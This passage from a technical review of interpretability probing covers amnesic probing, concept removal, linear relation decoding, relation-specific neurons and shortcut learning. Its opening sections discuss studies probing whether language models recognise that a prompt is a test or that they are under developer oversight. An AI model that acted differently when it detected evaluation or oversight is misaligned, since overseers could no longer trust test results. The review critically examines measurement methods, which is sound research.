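Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused the two-by-two data in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026). They first asked models directly whether a prompt was a test. The best AUC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary chat transcripts fell to about chance.

They also built probes from separate pairs of test-like and everyday prompts and applied them to the two-by-two data. They did not train these probes on the four sources, so the probes could not have learned the sources from the labels. For ten Gemma models, AUC at the best layer was 0.63 to 0.75, which is some evidence of a weak signal beyond format. However, the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and picking the highest of 25 or more layers on the test data inflates the result.

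Nayan and colleagues make a stronger claim about another dataset, made up of questions about whether the model is under developer oversight. Rewriting the prompts lowered one Gemma model's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They infer that the representation survives changes that disrupt the model's answers. But the rewrites in this comparison only added fixed text before or after the original prompt, such as a request for a particular answer format, so the probe could still use every cue in the original wording.

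In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau tried to keep surface cues out of the probe from the start in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They took the average difference in activations as a direction and tested it on everyday prompts and on MASK, a test of honesty. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

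Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their everyday and test prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect those differences because the 16 pairs hold them fixed. This means the direction could not have picked up the differences from the pairs, but it could still respond to something the test prompts share. For example, if "AI evaluator" suggests a more formal setting than "real user", the direction may partly encode formality, and MASK prompts may be more formal than casual chat.

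One of their own results suggests such a problem. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, they also averaged the probe's score over all the tokens of a prompt. In the middle and later layers, the average scores for MASK fell on the opposite side of everyday prompts from those for the other two tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. If the probe's direction encoded "this is a test", the scores for all three should fall on the same side.

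## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every check for word cues and still detect information that the model never uses. Researchers train the probe after the model, so training does not link the probe's output to the model's. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing and cites mixed evidence. In one study, models relied more on properties that were easier to extract, but other studies found that the probe's performance did not match the model's.

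The attention-head probe has this limitation too, and conditional probing does not remove it, because neither method tests what the model does with the information.

### Properties that a task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on just as many pairs with mixed tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

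The table shows the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
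| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, and a network that only added up those vectors did about as well on tense (82.2%). The probe could not have memorised particular verbs, because the verbs in its test data did not appear in its training data. The filter that selected the sentences agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89% of the time, so the "constant" data probably contained some exceptions.

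An artificial task avoids that problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less, perhaps because they had less capacity for information they didn't need.

### Removing a property

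To find out whether a model uses a property, one can delete it from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the direction it used. For a direction *w* of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

so that *w* · *h*′ = 0 and the probe can no longer read anything along *w*. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

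Removing directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT's last layer identified the correct word after these removals. It did so about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
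|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes detected the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical dependency is weak evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and deleting any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them.

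Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to predict a word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which deleting them at the last layer would not reveal.

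### When removal deletes the wrong thing

Amnesic probing depends on the probe finding the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use a cue such as "bridge" even when the activations contain a perfect signal for "crosses" and the cue therefore cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries. The first, *c*, is 1 if the sentence mentions a bridge and −1 if it does not. The second, *r*, is positive if the sentence expresses "crosses" and negative if it does not, and is farther from zero when the signal is clearer.

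| Sentence | *c* | *r* | Expresses "crosses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, faint signal | 1 | 1 | yes |
| No bridge, clear signal | −1 | 3 | yes |
| No bridge, faint signal | −1 | −1 | no |
| Bridge, clear signal | 1 | −3 | no |

A probe that reads only *r* gets all four right. But many training methods favor the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. With *r* alone, the margin is 1. With *c* + *r*, the scores are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and dividing by the length of the weights gives a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The best probe by this standard gives the cue as much weight as the relation, even though "bridge" is equally common in both groups. For the cue to get weight, it only has to agree with the label in the sentences closest to the boundary.

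Suppose the model uses only *c*. Removing the probe's direction changes the first entry from *c* to (*c* − *r*)/2, which is zero for both faint sentences. The first entry no longer shows whether they mention a bridge, so the model's output changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using the relation.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on real classifiers built on RoBERTa. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier on data in which this property did not vary, so the classifier had no reason to use it, and removing it should have made no difference. But whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for the removal, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On an artificial task, this happened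 even without a correlation. Stopping the removal early sometimes left the classifier more dependent on the unwanted property than before.

The random directions in amnesic probing do not protect against this error, because they are unlikely to contain the cue. A second control helps somewhat. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the deleted labels, retrained its output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. For the 12 parts of speech, it reached 97.3%, about as high as when they added the same labels to the intact activations. If the removal had mainly destroyed something else, the labels should not have restored accuracy so well. For grammatical dependency, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

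### Linear maps from subject to object

Another way to avoid a misleading probe is not to train one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived a linear rule from the model's own computation. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns the activation at "Davis", *s*, into a final activation that yields "trumpet". They approximated this step by

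$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

The matrix *W* records how much each entry of the final activation changes in response to a small change in each entry of *s*. Hernandez and colleagues calculated it for eight examples of the relation and averaged the results. The vector *b* is a constant, and *β* corrects for *W* underestimating the changes.

They tested the maps on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model completed correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. The maps did much worse on the subject's input vector, which no layer had processed yet, so word identity does not explain their success. When the relation was a company's chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J answered correctly for 69 companies. A linear readout can therefore fail even when the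 model has the knowledge.

The maps also allow a test of use. To change the predicted instrument from trumpet to guitar, one solves the equation backwards for the change in *s*:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

where *o* and *o*′ are the final activations for "trumpet" and "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues added this change to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue. For many relations it then gave the new answer, and these edits worked best for the relations that the maps fitted best (a correlation of 0.84). This is evidence that the model uses what the map reads.

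### A relation or a kind of answer

A map for "plays the instrument" might encode that relation, or it might retrieve whichever instrument the model associates with the subject. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personality traits all worked on one another's subjects, with an accuracy of around 0.65. The occupation map was more accurate on traits than the trait map was. Maps whose answers were countries also tended to work for one another. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations.

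One overlap came from spelling. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because a superlative like "largest" often begins with the same token as its adjective, and the test checks only the first token. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with universities. Their model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced "University" would match the model 59% of the time.

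Christ and colleagues trained their maps on correct answers, which makes them more like probes than the maps that Hernandez and colleagues derived from the model. But Rohweder and colleagues used derived maps in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and their results also suggest that much depends on the subject. They built a readout from prompts of the form "__ is known for", which mention no relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question about a relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking predicted how well the linear maps worked, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A linear map seems to work best when the model already associates the answer strongly with the subject.

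Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that a linear rule predicts a model's answers better or worse depending on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. In one case the rule partly recovered the model's wrong answers, so a good fit does not imply that the model has the fact right.

These findings leave open whether a model represents the relation separately. A useful test would use a subject with two answers of the same kind, such as Marie Curie, who was born in Poland and became a French citizen. A map that only extracts a country would give the same answer for her country of birth and her citizenship.

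### Neurons for particular relations

The model must also register which relation a question is about. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that do this in two Llama 2 models. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the neurons in the feed-forward networks by how well their average output distinguished questions about that relation from questions about the others. They then set the output of the top 3,000 neurons (of about 836,000 in the smaller model) to zero and asked 50 new questions per relation.

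For most relations, accuracy fell clearly, while switching off 3,000 random neurons hardly changed it. Some relations were very sensitive. Switching off just 50 neurons lowered the smaller model's accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%.

Liu and colleagues argue that these neurons must concern the relation, because the old and new questions have nothing else in common. But the questions also share their wording. Every question about a chief executive follows a template like "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", so a neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would rank highly. The answers can also overlap, since different landmarks may be in the same country. A neuron that promotes the names of countries would then look specific to the relation.

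Switching off the neurons also lowered accuracy in most cases when the researchers translated the questions into five other languages. This is evidence that the neurons don't depend on particular English words, though they could still respond to the concept of a chief executive wherever it comes up. In a question about where NVIDIA's CEO was born, a neuron for the relation between companies and their chief executives should matter less than one for birthplaces. Questions like this and "Who runs NVIDIA?", which asks for the CEO without using the word, would help test whether the neurons respond to the relation or the word.

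### A shortcut in the probe or in the model

A probe can rely on the word "bridge" even if the model uses the relation correctly. But models can take shortcuts too, and then even an accurate probe may be misleading about how the model behaves.

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, studied BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model may learn syntactic heuristics for this task, such as the rule that a sentence implies any shorter sentence it contains. The rule fails for "The judge near the lawyer slept", which contains "the lawyer slept". They found no such heuristics in BERT before it was trained for the task. The heuristics emerged during that training, and layers near the output contributed most. BERT still retained information relevant to the task, so a probe could find that information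 even though the model relied on shortcuts for its answers.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to predict when a shortcut that a probe can detect will affect a model. Singh trained two models with about a billion parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In some training sets, negative reviews were almost always in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In others, the label "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" gave away the answer. Singh then trained one probe for sentiment and one for the shortcut, and measured how closely their weights aligned:

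$$\left|\cos(w_{\text{task}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})\right| = \frac{|w_{\text{task}} \cdot w_{\text{shortcut}}|}{\|w_{\text{task}}\|\,\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|}$$

A value of 0 means that the two directions are at right angles, and 1 means that they coincide.

When the shortcut was present in 99% of the training reviews, capitals reduced accuracy the most. On reviews without the shortcut, the Llama model's accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after normal training. The speaker label reduced accuracy less, although probes could detect it perfectly or almost perfectly, and its direction was less aligned with sentiment. Singh concludes that alignment with sentiment matters more than whether a probe can detect the shortcut.

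The first part of that conclusion is shaky. Llama's accuracy still differed by about 30 points with and without the speaker-label shortcut. A third shortcut, based on words shared between two sentences, had similarly low alignment but a difference of only 15 points. Penalising alignment during training raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, an odd coincidence. The speaker label still shows that a cue can be easy to detect without controlling every answer.

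Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of shortcut by changing the cue and comparing the probe's output with the model's. If adding "bridge" changes the probe's prediction but not the model's answers about the sentence, the shortcut is probably in the probe. If the model's answers also become wrong, the model is using a shortcut too.

### What an intervention has to change

An intervention can support a claim of relational knowledge only if it changes the relation and the words that signal it separately, holding the other fixed each time. It also has to test an answer that the input does not supply.

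Suppose a researcher has found a direction *w* that seems to tell a country's capital from its largest city. The researcher takes the value along *w* from a source prompt about Canada and inserts it into the target prompt "The largest city in Turkey is", which the model normally completes with "Istanbul":

$$h'_{\text{target}} = h_{\text{target}} + (w \cdot h_{\text{source}} - w \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,w$$

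Here *w* has length one, and both activations come from the last token at the same layer. The table shows what the model should answer about Turkey.

| Source prompt | If *w* carries the relation | If *w* carries the word "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is | Ankara | Ankara |
| Canada's capital is smaller than its largest city, which is | Istanbul | Ankara |
| Canada's seat of government is the city of | Ankara | Istanbul |

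The first prompt alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but the other two prompts can. The source prompt uses a different country and neither prompt mentions Ankara, so if the model answers "Ankara", it must have combined the inserted relation with something it had stored about Turkey. If it answers "Ottawa", the direction encoded the answer rather than the relation.

Both relations have cities as answers, so a direction that only promotes city names would fail the test. The test should exclude countries like Mexico, whose name reveals its capital, and countries whose capital is also their largest city. Changes of the same size along random directions should not change the answers.

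A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model may have several ways to reach an answer. Liu and colleagues found 103 answers that the smaller Llama model got right with 1,000 neurons switched off but wrong with 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got only 25 of those answers wrong. It got the other 78 right with either group switched off alone, so testing each group separately would have made both look unimportant.
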